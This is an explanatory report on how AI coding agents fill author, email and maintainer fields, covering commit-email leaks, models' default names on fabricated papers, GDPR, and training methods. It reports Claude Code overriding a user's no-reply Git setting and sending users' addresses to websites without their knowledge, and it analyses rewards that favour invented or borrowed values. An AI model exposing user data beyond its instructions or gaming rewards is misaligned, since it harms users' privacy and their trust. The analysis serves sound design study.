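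According to GitHub's *Private emails, now more private*, Git uses a commit's email address to associate the commit with its author, and pushing the commit to a public repository publishes the address. GitHub looks for the address among those its users have added to their accounts. If it finds a match, it shows that user's account beside the commit, whatever name the commit gives. An agent could therefore put the name "fencepost" on a commit and still expose Joan, if it used the work address she has registered with her railtimes account.

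GitHub also offers each user a "no-reply" address to put in commits instead of their own. This keeps the user's email address private, but GitHub still associates the commits with the account. To keep her projects apart, Joan needs two accounts and has to use the right no-reply address in each project.

Mistakes are hard to undo because Git computes a commit's ID from its contents, including the address. If Joan corrects the address, the ID changes. Each commit also contains the ID of the one before it, so the IDs of all later commits change too. This is a small nuisance if the commits are still only on her computer. Once she has published them, other people may hold copies with the old address. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, warns that rewriting published history affects every copy and open branch that contains the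 commits, and may not remove every public copy.

GitHub can block a push that would reveal a private address, but according to the guide, it checks only the most recent commit. If Joan's agent makes ten commits with her private address and an eleventh with the right one, the push may go through.

### Three complaints about commits

Each of the following complaints comes from one user, so together they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

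The first is the closest to Joan's situation. In *Background Agents*, a 2025 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes having two GitHub accounts, the main one of which their Cursor account belonged to. They set up Git and Cursor's GitHub access for the second account, then started a background agent on a project there. The agent's pull request, a proposed set of changes, contained commits credited to "cursoragent" and to the main account, so anyone who could see the pull request could connect the two accounts.

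The second complaint, Hexcles's *Cloud Agent injects the wrong email in the Co-authored-by git hook*, is also about Cursor. A "Co-authored-by" line at the end of a commit message credits a second author by name and email address. Hexcles had registered with Cursor under a work address and was using its agent on an employer's project, but the line contained Hexcles's personal address. A reply on the forum explained that Cursor always uses the primary address of the user's GitHub account. It agreed that this was "not ideal", but the only workaround it offered was changing the primary address.

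In Hexcles's case, then, the product set the address by a fixed rule, and the model probably did not choose it. The same could be true of the first complaint, since Cursor identified that user mainly through the first GitHub account. Better judgment by the model would not prevent errors of this kind.

The third complaint does involve the model. On 25 July 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that version 2.1.220 put the signed-in account's email address into the model's context under the heading "userEmail". The user had set up Git with a no-reply address. According to Aident AI's description of the report, Claude Code overrode this setting in ten commits by adding `-c user.email=` and the personal address to its commands. The commits were local, so the report doesn't show that anyone else saw the address. When Aident AI wrote about the issue, it was still open,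 and Anthropic had not explained there why the address was in the context.

All three are borrowed identifiers, so a test that looks only for made-up values would have found nothing wrong.

### An address that Anthropic added to prevent made-up names

*Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation, which came in November. Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team said users had complained that Claude made up names for lines such as `@author`, which programmers often put in a comment at the top of a file. Anthropic therefore gave the model the account's email address so that it would know who the user was. Claude then used the address in other places too.

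Some of those places were web requests. A web request can include a "User-Agent" header, which identifies the software that sent it, and some site operators ask automated programs to include a contact address there. When Claude wrote such a request itself, it sometimes put the user's address in this identity field because the address was in its context. The user didn't know that the site operator had asked for a contact.

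Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code*, collected the public reports:

- On 25 April, a user asked for a way to keep the address out of the context. The request was later closed as not planned.
- On 18 September, a developer reported that Claude Code had sent the address to crates.io, a site that distributes packages for the Rust programming language.
- On 24 October, a user reported nine requests that contained the address. Three subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, had sent them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while looking for financial documents.
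- On 29 October, another developer reported 15 such requests from four projects between August and October. Some went to the SEC and others to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In one operation, the agent sent the address six times without mentioning it.

These users found the requests by searching their own session histories, so their counts don't measure how many people were affected or how often Claude sent an address when it had the chance. A borrowed address can link projects as well as reveal a mailbox. If two of the four projects contacted the same agency, its server logs may now contain the same address beside both sets of requests.

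The user whose complaint drew wide attention on 5 November also reported receiving dozens of scam emails a day and blamed the leak for them. Lazzaroni notes that nobody has established this connection.

Anthropic had already tried an instruction, which its Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) records on 17 August. It told the model to use the address only to identify the user, and to pass it to an unrelated service only at the user's request. The nine requests to the SEC came later, on 26 September and 3 October, so if that user's version was up to date, the instruction was in place and didn't work. Cornelißen suggests that the model weighs such an instruction against other signals, such as a website's request for a contact.

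On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that asks the user before a web or shell command sends the address to the network. Hallie acknowledged that it misses some cases, such as when Claude writes a script and then runs it. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed the check. It now refuses, without asking, only shell commands that contain the address and mention a User-Agent. Neither version seems designed for the July complaint, because making a commit sends nothing to the network and the later command that publishes it doesn't contain the address.

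Anthropic also apologised. Claessens (2026), in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, likewise reports that the company admitted the problem and began releasing fixes. Hallie said that a coming release would remove the address from the context. That would stop this leak, but the model would again have an `@author` line to fill and no value for it, as it did when users complained about invented authors.

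### How a made-up name could persist

A name that an agent invents and uses on only one page links nothing. If the name outlasts the task, the owner's other projects may repeat it, and it can then do as much damage as a borrowed address. This could happen in at least three ways, which are inferred from how the tools work rather than from observed cases.

**Saved settings.** Git can store an identity for one repository or for every repository on the computer. If no identity is set and Git can't infer one, the commit fails and Git prints commands for setting one. These include the option `--global`, which saves the identity for the whole computer. Suppose Joan's agent gets this message while working on quietphone, makes up the handle tin-heron-408 and runs the suggested commands. Git will then put the handle on her commits to railtimes too, unless railtimes has its own setting. This can happen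 even if the agent remembers nothing, and Joan may make the commit that links the two projects herself, months later.

Other tools have similar files. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) recommends a few lines in a user's Claude Code settings that make "Claude Code" the author of its commits, with the address noreply@anthropic.com. A companion piece, *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026), does the same for OpenAI's Codex, which by default commits under the user's identity. These settings let a team see which changes an agent made. The names and addresses are safe to repeat because many people can share them. If the same lines contained a rare handle, it would appear in all of one person's projects and could link them.

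**Memory.** An agent may save the handle in notes that Joan's two projects share, and find it there while working on either one.

**Copied files.** Joan might start a new project by copying quietphone's folder, since its build files already work. She would also copy the author line in the metadata and the copyright line in the licence. People often overlook such lines, as suggested by the commits Amreen and colleagues found under the placeholder "Your Name".

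In each case, the agent invents the handle only once. The handle is then stored in a settings file, a note or a project file, where it looks exactly like a value Joan chose. An agent that has learned to copy values from its context and never invent them would copy this one. A rule against invention would therefore help only if it applied the first time.

### The default location in Kansas

False links can do serious harm even when the default value was never meant to identify anyone. Kashmir Hill described the best-known example in a 2016 article for the news site Fusion.

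MaxMind sells a database of the likely locations of internet addresses. When it knew only that an address was in the United States, it gave a point near the centre of the country, rounded to 38° north and 97° west. That point happened to be on a farm near Potwin, Kansas. By the time Hill wrote, the database placed more than 600 million internet addresses there.

For years, people who had looked up the source of a scam or a threat arrived at the farm. The visitors included FBI agents, federal marshals, tax collectors and ambulance crews searching for suicidal veterans. Angry strangers accused the residents of fraud, and one left a broken toilet in the driveway. MaxMind told Hill that it had always advertised the database as accurate only to a city or postal code. After she contacted the company, it moved the default point to the middle of a lake.

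The database required coordinates, and no pair of coordinates means "somewhere in the United States". MaxMind's entry was therefore far more precise than what the company knew, like an invented name in a required text field. A person who looked up one internet address saw one location and couldn't tell that millions of other addresses shared it. Similarly, someone who reads "Marcus Chen" on a package page can't see how many unrelated packages carry the name.

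The lake is a better default because nobody lives there. The comparison is limited, though, because a company can move a default location with one change to its database, while nobody can withdraw the names that agents have already written into other people's records.

### One default name on 77 papers

Academic repositories provide the clearest evidence that default names reach public records. Brzozowski and Chung tested which names models favour, then looked at Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone can upload a paper there and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases can collect.

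A search for two journal titles found in suspicious papers, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, returned 1,661 records without using any author names. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 were attributed to journals that had no entry in Crossref, the main register of published papers. Elena Vasquez, Claude's old default name for a fictional expert, was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Liam Chen had 74 and Sofia Jensen had 48.

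The Zenodo records appear to have been deliberately fabricated in bulk. They listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026, when someone uploaded about 25 papers a day. Brzozowski and Chung treat the gap in dates as proof of backdating. Honest researchers also upload old papers years later, so the gap alone would not prove it, but it is convincing here because the journals appear to be fake, the uploads came in a burst, and the most common author name is one that Claude favoured in 2025.

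Whoever ran the scheme wanted authors who didn't exist, which is different from an agent filling in a form for a user like Joan. But the scheme shows that a model's default name can pass through an automated process and end up in dozens of permanent records. Among the most frequent authors, only Elena Vasquez was also a default in the tests of models. The process may have taken the other names from a list, since eight Italian-sounding ones appeared on exactly 17 papers each.

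Someone who trusted these records would see a scientist with 77 publications, and a program might too. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had none of the 1,655 records as of May 2026, but it listed two papers by Elara Voss, GPT's default name, under a single author number. One paper came from a conference in North Macedonia, and the other, which gave a false affiliation with the Max Planck institutes, was in a journal with a reputation for publishing almost anything. By giving them the same author number, Semantic Scholar attributes both papers to one person, but the records would look the same if two unconnected people had each accepted a model's suggestion.

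Brzozowski and Chung found similar papers on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists. One profile listed 35 papers without a single citation, on subjects from oil refining to farm advice. A paper from October 2024 listed Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne among its authors, combining default names from two companies' models. The monthly number of ResearchGate pages on which two of the default surnames appeared together rose to 62 in April 2026, while the number for a comparison group of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11. A change in how the search engine indexes ResearchGate would have affected both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. However, surnames alone can't show which authors were invented.

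### People who already have the name or address

Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that real people are called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. In the cases they describe, they found nobody by that name working in the stated field at the stated institution, but they can't rule out that some of the names belong to real researchers. A real Elena Vasquez who applies for a job may have to explain that she didn't write 77 papers that carry her name.

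A real Elena Vasquez could also come under suspicion for papers she did write. Brzozowski and Chung propose searching for models' default names to find machine-written material. This worked for them because they checked the results by hand. An editor who distrusted every submission from an Elena Vasquez would be punishing her because models often generate her name.

An invented email address can do harm more directly, because messages sent to it may reach someone. In 2008, Brian Krebs wrote in *The Washington Post* about Chet Faliszek, a programmer who owned the domain donotreply.com. Companies, including banks, had put addresses at that domain on their automatic emails to mean "no address", presumably because they assumed nobody owned it. When customers replied, Faliszek received their messages, some containing private information. Internet standards reserve example.com so that people can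 use an address that doesn't work.

An agent that invents an address like peter.hallam at a large email provider will often pick one that someone already uses. That person might receive reports of security holes in quietphone, or threats from people who sell stalking software, while Joan receives neither. If the agent also uses the address to register quietphone's account, the person who owns the address can probably reset the password and take over the project. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents do this.

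If such an address were used in a Git commit, GitHub would also credit the stranger with the work, because it matches addresses to accounts without checking that the committer owns the address. The stranger's account would then appear in quietphone's history, which other services may rely on.

Crediting an agent as co-author can cause confusion about who contributed to a project. In *Vercel Hobby plan deployment blocked by Claude Code AI co-author attribution*, a user complains that Vercel, a website hosting company, blocked a project for having more than one contributor. The user blamed a line that credited Claude as co-author and removed the commit, but the block remained. A reply in the thread said that Claude was not the cause, and that another GitHub user, with a name starting with "c" and a username ending in four digits, had committed to the project.

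That user may have been a real collaborator whom the owner had forgotten, or a commit may have contained an address belonging to a stranger's account, which would make this a false link that did practical harm. The thread doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a service can act on commit identities in a way the project's owner can't easily check, since the reply left out the username to protect the other person.

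### When an invented name counts as personal data

European law can apply to an invented name even though the name is false. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4 as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information doesn't have to be true. The EU's data protection authorities said so in Opinion 4/2007, pointing out that the law gives people a right to correct false information.

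What matters is whether the name relates to someone. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. Applied to the name Peter Hallam, this gives different answers in different places:

- In a file of made-up test customers, the name relates to nobody and is not personal data.
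- In quietphone's maintainer field, it describes the program's author. It is Joan's personal data if someone could identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's draft guidelines set a low bar for this.
- For a real Peter Hallam, the answer is less clear. The agent did not mean him, and the page contains no other facts about him. But if quietphone's enemies find him through the page, it has an effect on him, and he could argue that it relates to him too.

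No court appears to have decided a case like the third. Hallam's argument would be much stronger if the site had also linked the page to his own account.

If the name is personal data, Article 5 requires it to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. For a public package page, that probably includes the company that runs the site. It is harder to say who else is a controller when an agent chose the name, and the answer may depend on whether Joan or an employer set the agent to work.

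Whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. The court in *Nowak* said that wrong answers in an exam script are not inaccurate data, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, a pseudonym is not inaccurate just because it isn't a legal name. If the maintainer field is there to give the project a public label, "fencepost" is accurate, and even an invented handle may be acceptable once Joan adopts it. "Peter Hallam" is inaccurate if readers use the field to learn who wrote the program or whom to contact.

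A general warning that the agent may make things up would probably not satisfy this duty. In 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded that telling users about the chatbot's limited reliability helped with transparency but was not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The task force was considering chat answers, which usually go to one person, whereas a wrong name on a public page reaches more people and stays there.

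Joan could ask the site to correct the name under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, to erase it under Article 17. The site must then tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the change, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. Because anyone could copy the page, that exception may cover most recipients. Even after the page is corrected, every downloaded copy of the release would still contain the old name.

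## Should an agent leave the field blank, ask, or fill it another way?

Corrections rarely reach every copy of a published name, so how an agent first handles an identity field matters most. Joan's agent has six options for quietphone's maintainer field, apart from using a value from her other files.

| Choice | What the field would hold | Link to Joan's other records | Misleads readers? | Interrupts Joan? | Can the release go ahead? |
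|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | nothing | Almost none, if blanks are common | No | No | Only if the field is optional |
| Question | fencepost, once Joan answers | Nothing new, because quietphone already uses the handle | No | Yes | After she answers |
| Open placeholder | unknown | Little, if many records use the same wording | No | No | Usually, unless the site checks the value |
| Declared agent identity | Claude Code | Reveals the tool | Yes, if readers expect a person to contact | No | Usually |
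| Fresh random pseudonym | 9f3ac27e51b08d64 | None, if it appears only once | Hardly, because it is plainly a handle | No | Usually, unless the site wants a legal name |
| Plausible invented name | Peter Hallam | None, if it appears only once, but strangers may share it | Yes | No | Usually |

Asking gives the best result, but it interrupts the user and makes the agent wait. Inventing a plausible name is the weakest option. Its only advantage over a random pseudonym is that it can work in a form that requires a first name and surname, but the people who run such forms often want to know who someone really is.

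These judgements follow from how fields and match weights work. Nobody appears to have compared the six options in tests of agents.

### How much a blank or a placeholder reveals

Two blank fields are weak evidence of a common owner because so many records leave the field blank. Suppose that 60% of packages list no maintainer and that Joan's agent always leaves the field blank. The match weight, log₂(*c*/*p*), is then log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.7 bits, which would raise odds of one in a million to 1.7 in a million. Joan's risk is lower still, because railtimes lists her legal name, so the two fields don't match.

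Leaving the field blank is safer on sites where blanks are more common. If 1% of packages left the field empty, two blanks could provide up to 6.6 bits of evidence linking the two packages. If "unknown" appeared on one package in 1,000, a match on it could provide up to 10 bits. An agent should therefore use whatever placeholder is usual on the site. A considerate phrase of its own, such as "maintainer prefers not to be named", might appear only on packages it had prepared for Joan.

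Some software fills in blank fields automatically. If Joan's agent gives no author when it commits a change to quietphone, Git uses the identity in her settings, which could be her legal name and work email address. An agent that wants to leave an author field blank has to check what the program will put there.

Internet standards provide placeholders for email addresses. In RFC 2606, *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, Eastlake and Panitz (1999) set aside example.com, example.net and example.org, along with endings such as ".example", ".test" and ".invalid". They intended ".invalid" for obviously wrong addresses, so it suits a missing address better than example.com, which a reader might take for leftover sample text. In RFC 6761, Cheshire and Krochmal (2013) added that software should treat every name ending in ".invalid" as nonexistent.

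The standards reserve only the part after the @ sign. If an agent writes tin-heron-408@example.com on both of Joan's projects, the handle links the projects as well as it would at a real email provider. A reserved address also fails when a site sends a confirmation link. The agent then needs a working mailbox, and Joan should decide which one.

### Random pseudonyms that stay separate

A random pseudonym should come from a random generator, not from the model itself. Irregular found that models repeat the passwords they make up, and they may repeat handles too. The command `openssl rand -hex 8` returns 16 characters with 64 bits of entropy. If a million agents each ran it once, the chance that any two would get the same string would be about one in 37 million. A string this rare would link any two pages it appeared on, so it is safe only if it is used on one page.

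Even two different random strings can provide some evidence that the same person is behind both, because the strings look alike. Suppose Joan had a second pseudonymous project, and her agent gave each project a fresh string of 16 characters. If only one maintainer in 100,000 had a name in that format, the shared format could provide up to 16.6 bits of evidence. A handle made of two words and a number, drawn at random from long lists, would look more like the handles people choose.

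A maintainer's name should also stay the same from one release to the next, because a new pseudonym each time would suggest that somebody had taken over the project. But if the agent saves the pseudonym in its notes or in Git's settings, the same name may end up in Joan's other projects.

Network engineers have dealt with a similar conflict. Gont and Arce (2023), in RFC 9415, *On the Generation of Transient Numeric Identifiers*, give advice on the numbers that network software generates, such as the part of an internet address that identifies a device. They warn that an identifier used in several contexts lets an observer correlate what a device does in each. Where a number has to stay the same within one context, they describe computing it from the context and a secret key. An agent could generate handles in the same way:

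handle = F(secret key, project name)

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Every release of quietphone would get the same handle, any other project would get a different one, and the agent would not have to store the handles. The key must stay secret, because anyone who obtained it could compute all the handles and connect the projects. Gont and Arce wrote about numbers in network protocols, so using their method for names extends it.

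### Signing as the agent

An agent can also put its own name in the field. According to VelvetShark's *TIL*, a guide updated in November 2026, Claude Code by default adds a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, to commits. Users can switch the line off, but earlier commits keep it.

Openly identifying the agent helps whoever checks its work. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt recommends giving agents their own GitHub account. The owner can then limit the account to certain projects, set different review rules for its changes and search the history for everything it did. Poehnelt passes the agent's name and email address to Git through environment variables that apply to a single command. This avoids one way an identity can spread, because Git saves nothing that a later commit to another project could pick up.

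The account can still link projects. Poehnelt suggests giving it a name like "yourname-bot" and adding it to the owner's repositories. If Joan did this for both projects, quietphone's history would show her name and an account that also works on railtimes. To keep the projects separate, she could use a different account with an unrelated name for each, or have the agent sign its commits with a vendor's shared address.

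The model's name shows which tool Joan uses but reveals little about who she is, because many people use the same model. Turning the line off may not hide the tool, since Ghaleb found that the wording of commit messages and descriptions can reveal which agent wrote them. Joan may still want to keep the tool private, for instance if her employer forbids it.

Commits from Claude Code's cloud sessions also include a link to the session by default. If Joan used one session to change both projects, the same link would presumably appear in both histories and connect them, even for people who couldn't open it.

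Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.281 reject `"attribution": false`, the newest form of the setting that controls these lines, and ignore the whole settings file. If Joan had also followed Tietze and used that file to make Claude the author of its commits, Git would probably fall back on her own name on a computer with an older version.

A declared agent identity is accurate in a field that records who made a change. It doesn't suit quietphone's maintainer field, because people use that field to find someone who can fix a bug, and a report of a security hole sent to noreply@anthropic.com would probably get no reply.

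### The case for filling the field

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, argues that delegating work would be pointless if the agent stopped at every gap. Confirming every step would often be impractical, and users who have to confirm many trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. If Joan's agent asked about every forum username, she might pay less attention when it asked whether to publish quietphone.

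A site may also require a username before it displays a manual that the agent needs, and Joan gains little if the agent stops there. Asking her might leave her worse off if she is busy and types the handle she always uses. A pseudonym that the agent generates for that site contains no real data, and if it appears nowhere else, it can protect her as well as a blank would.

An agent could be better than its user at using a different name on each site. Inventing and remembering separate names is tedious, and many people prefer to keep one username. An agent with a random generator can easily make a new name every time, so a rule against all invented identifiers would prevent an improvement in privacy.

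### The case for restraint

Joan can't correct a choice she never sees. The users who caught Claude Code sending out their email addresses knew what to search for in their session histories, but Joan would have no reason to search hers for "Peter Hallam".

The agent also lacks the most important information. It might guess from quietphone's subject that the author has enemies, but unless Joan tells it, it can't know that she has to hide her employer from them, or which names she has used elsewhere. A more capable model would have the same problem, because these facts are private.

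If the field is optional, the agent gains almost nothing by filling it. A working contact would help people report bugs in quietphone, but an invented one would only make them think they had reported bugs when they hadn't.

Whether to ask depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Joan needs one minute to answer a question. If a wrong name would stay on her own computer and take a minute to correct, asking never saves her time. If the name would be public and take her eight hours to correct, asking saves time on average when the agent would be wrong more than once in 480 cases. In quietphone's case, correcting the page might not undo the harm at all, so asking is worthwhile at even lower error rates.

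The agent can also choose when to ask. It could build the release, run the tests and write the release notes first, then send Joan all its open questions in one message just before publishing. This would interrupt her only once, and every choice would be easy to change until then.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI expects its models to fill some gaps themselves. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes agents as filling in details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The Model Spec in force at the time told the model to make a safe guess when the user's intent was unclear, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It also told the model to avoid trivial questions and to favour caution when a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences.

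In that version, OpenAI counted web requests containing sensitive user data as side effects, which the model should minimise. It also warned that a tool call can be risky if the recipient asks for information the task doesn't need. Many optional name fields would fit that description.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. It said in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the "user" level, where a user can override it explicitly. Joan could therefore tell the agent to publish without worrying about side effects, but her silence would not count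 as permission.

A related rule, which remains at the root level, is that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent following this rule shouldn't put made-up names in a form just because it looks like a practice exercise.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a section on using context, which tells the model not to use information "merely because it is available", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). If something is unclear or sensitive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. A request made in one situation doesn't count as a lasting preference unless the user says so.

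*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes another example from the new version. A user who once told the model about her pregnancy asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and the message must not reveal the pregnancy. Joan's legal name is a similar case. The agent knows it, and it belongs on railtimes, but neither fact makes it suitable for quietphone. These rules therefore give clear grounds against borrowing her legal name to fill the field. They give less guidance on the name Peter Hallam, which doesn't come from a private context, though the rule about disclosing assumptions would at least require the agent to mention it.

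*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main statement of how its models should behave, gives similar general advice. It tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. For long tasks, where waiting for an answer can take a lot of time, it suggests finding a way to put a question to a human, or making choices clear and reversible, while continuing with other work. A public maintainer name is hard to reverse, so this advice favours settling it before the release.

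The constitution also says Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it interacts with. Listing an invented maintainer called Peter Hallam would mislead readers of the package page, though it is debatable whether the agent interacts with them. An obvious handle avoids the question because readers wouldn't mistake it for a real name.

For the models available in October 2025, Anthropic advised developers to use the larger ones for ambiguous requests because they ask for clarification when needed, and warned that the small Haiku models might infer missing parameters. Its 2024 documentation included a stricter sample prompt, which instructed the model to ask for any missing required value instead of calling the tool, even with a filler value, and not to ask about missing optional values. That prompt would rule out filling a required maintainer field with either "unknown" or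 "Peter Hallam".

None of these rules mentions usernames, author lines or maintainer fields. A product rule for Claude Code comes closer. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) reports that a July release clarified the instructions on creating public repositories, releases and packages, and on sending out sensitive details such as identifiers. Such an instruction might keep Joan's work address off quietphone's page, but it might not stop an invented name, which isn't sensitive until it appears somewhere else.

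Anthropic has also described a check in Claude Code that blocked an agent from sharing a script through GitHub's Gist service, because the user might consider the script confidential. The agent was only seeking help with debugging, but it would have published the script without the user's agreement. Publishing a maintainer's name without that agreement raises the same concern on a smaller scale.

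### A decision rule

An agent could apply these considerations by asking four questions in order.

1. **Does the task need the field?** If the form accepts a blank and the task works without a value, the agent leaves the field empty, after checking that the software won't fill it from saved settings.
2. **Has the user already authorised a value for this context?** If so, the agent uses it. A name that the user gave for this project qualifies, as does an identity saved for this repository alone. A name in another project or in the computer's general settings does not.
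3. **Will the result be public or lasting?** If it will be neither, the agent can use an open placeholder and mention it in its report, without interrupting anyone.
4. **Can the user answer a question?** If so, the agent asks before it publishes or sends anything. If not, it uses an open placeholder. Where the form needs a unique handle, it generates a fresh pseudonym and tells the user what it wrote and where. If the recipient needs a true identity or a working contact, the agent prepares the form but doesn't submit it.

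Answering the second question may settle Joan's case without interrupting her. If quietphone's earlier releases name fencepost as the maintainer, the agent can write fencepost again. An observer learns almost nothing new when the agent repeats a name that is already public on the same project, even if an earlier agent invented it. An invented name may still mislead readers, though, so the agent should mention the name to Joan if it has reason to doubt that she chose it.

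The next table applies the rule to other situations.

| Situation | Question that settles it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| quietphone's first release, on a site that accepts a blank maintainer | 1 | Leaves the field empty |
| A test database that the agent will delete after an hour | 3 | Enters "test" and an address ending in ".invalid" |
| quietphone's first release, through a tool that requires a maintainer, with Joan at her desk | 4 | Prepares everything, then asks her for the name |
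| A forum that requires a username to show a manual, with Joan asleep | 4 | Generates a random handle and reports it to her |
| A bank form that asks for the account holder's name, with Joan asleep | 4 | Saves a draft and waits |

The forum case is the most disputable. Some sites forbid automated accounts or require real names, and Joan might not want an account there. The rule only covers what to write in the field, so the agent first needs her permission to register accounts. If she has given permission, a random handle exposes her less than her usual one, and she can use her record of the handle to close the account later.

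## Can models be trained to ask or leave a field blank?

Training can make a model ask for missing values more often, but it can also make the model ask needlessly or hold back when it should act. The published training work doesn't seem to cover names, usernames or author lines, and nearly all of it concerns required fields. Developers could use this kind of training to teach an agent part of the decision rule for Joan's projects, but nobody has measured how well the trained agent would follow it.

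### Making examples with a missing value

Models can learn to ask by imitating examples, and developers can make these by removing something from a complete one. For quietphone, the process would go like this:

1. Take a complete request, such as "Publish version 2.1 of quietphone with fencepost as the maintainer", and the tool call that fulfils it.
2. Delete one argument. A language model rewrites the request without the word "fencepost".
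3. Have the model write the question that the assistant should ask, which is whom to list as maintainer, and the user's answer.
4. End the example with the original tool call.

IBM researchers used this method in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*. In one example, a user wants to know the monthly payment on a $35,000 car, and the assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan before it calls the calculator. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 conversations, some of which had a missing value, and tested them on BFCL.

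| Model | Missing value, before | Missing value, after | Nothing missing, before | Nothing missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 30.5% | 12.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 19.0% | 16.5% | 28.5% | 39.5% |

These results don't show that the models learned to ask. All three improved more on ordinary conversations than on those with a missing value, so much of the gain probably came from generally better tool use. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can pass BFCL's missing-value conversations without asking anything. In a smaller experiment, the IBM researchers left out all the simulated mistakes, which include missing tools and failed calls as well as missing values. The missing-value score fell from 22.0% to 19.0%, but leaving out an unrelated consistency check lowered it almost as much, to 19.5%.

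Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, also withhold required arguments, but their examples end with the incomplete request. The correct response is to make no call, so a model can learn not to call without learning what to ask. Their trained model correctly made no call in 31.2% of the relevant cases in one outside dataset and 54.3% in another. Models trained on rival datasets scored 28.5% and 56.3%. The paper doesn't report incomplete requests separately from other requests that need no call, so the effect of withholding arguments is unknown.

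*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested how models choose between calling a tool, asking a question, saying that they can't help, and answering directly. In this test, a direct answer is always made up. The study compared plain imitation with preference training, which pairs a good response with a bad one, such as a question with a call that contains an invented value. The table gives results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

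| Training | Right decision, 4B | Correct tool calls, 4B | Right decision, 8B | Correct tool calls, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use data | 47.8% | 57.9% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| Imitation, with When2Call examples added | 67.8% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| Preference training on When2Call examples | 69.1% | 54.0% | 70.0% | 62.5% |

Imitation training made both models too cautious, and they got fewer ordinary tool calls right. Preference training avoided this drop in accuracy in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one.

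### What a reward has to penalise

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the task is to publish quietphone through a tool that requires a maintainer's name, and a checker gives 1 point if the release goes out. Leaving the field blank scores 0 because the release fails, while inventing "Peter Hallam" scores 1. Asking Joan also leads to a release, but it scores 0.9 because the developer deducts 0.1 for interrupting her. Training therefore favors inventing a name.

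If a second check catches one invention in five and deducts *P* points each time, inventing earns 1 − *P*/5 on average. Asking then scores better than inventing once *P* exceeds 0.5. If nobody can answer, the agent's only honest choice is to leave the field blank, and *P* has to exceed 5 for that to score better than inventing.

| Penalty *P* | Average reward for inventing | Best policy if Joan can answer | Best policy if she can't |
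|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Invent | Invent |
| 1 | 0.8 | Ask | Invent |
| 6 | −0.2 | Ask | Leave it blank |

If the check caught every invention, penalties above 0.1 and 1 would be enough. Inventions should be easy to detect in synthetic examples, because the developer knows which value the pipeline deleted. The developer could also give half a point to an agent that stops and explains what is missing, which would halve the penalty needed when nobody can answer.

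Joan's work address was not invented, so under this reward an agent that borrows it still passes both checks and gets the full point, which is more than it would get for asking. Training against invention alone could therefore teach an agent to borrow. To prevent this, the checker needs a record of which values belong to which project.

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift from one error to another in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded a small Qwen3 model for choosing correctly among the four responses in When2Call, calls to nonexistent tools fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but made-up direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. The share of wrong decisions that the model made with high confidence also rose, from 34.5% to 70.2%, which would be a problem for any agent that asks only when its confidence is low.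 They then added a term that rewards the model for being more certain of right decisions than of wrong ones. Overall accuracy reached 80.8%, compared with 72.5% for the simpler reward and 69.4% before training.

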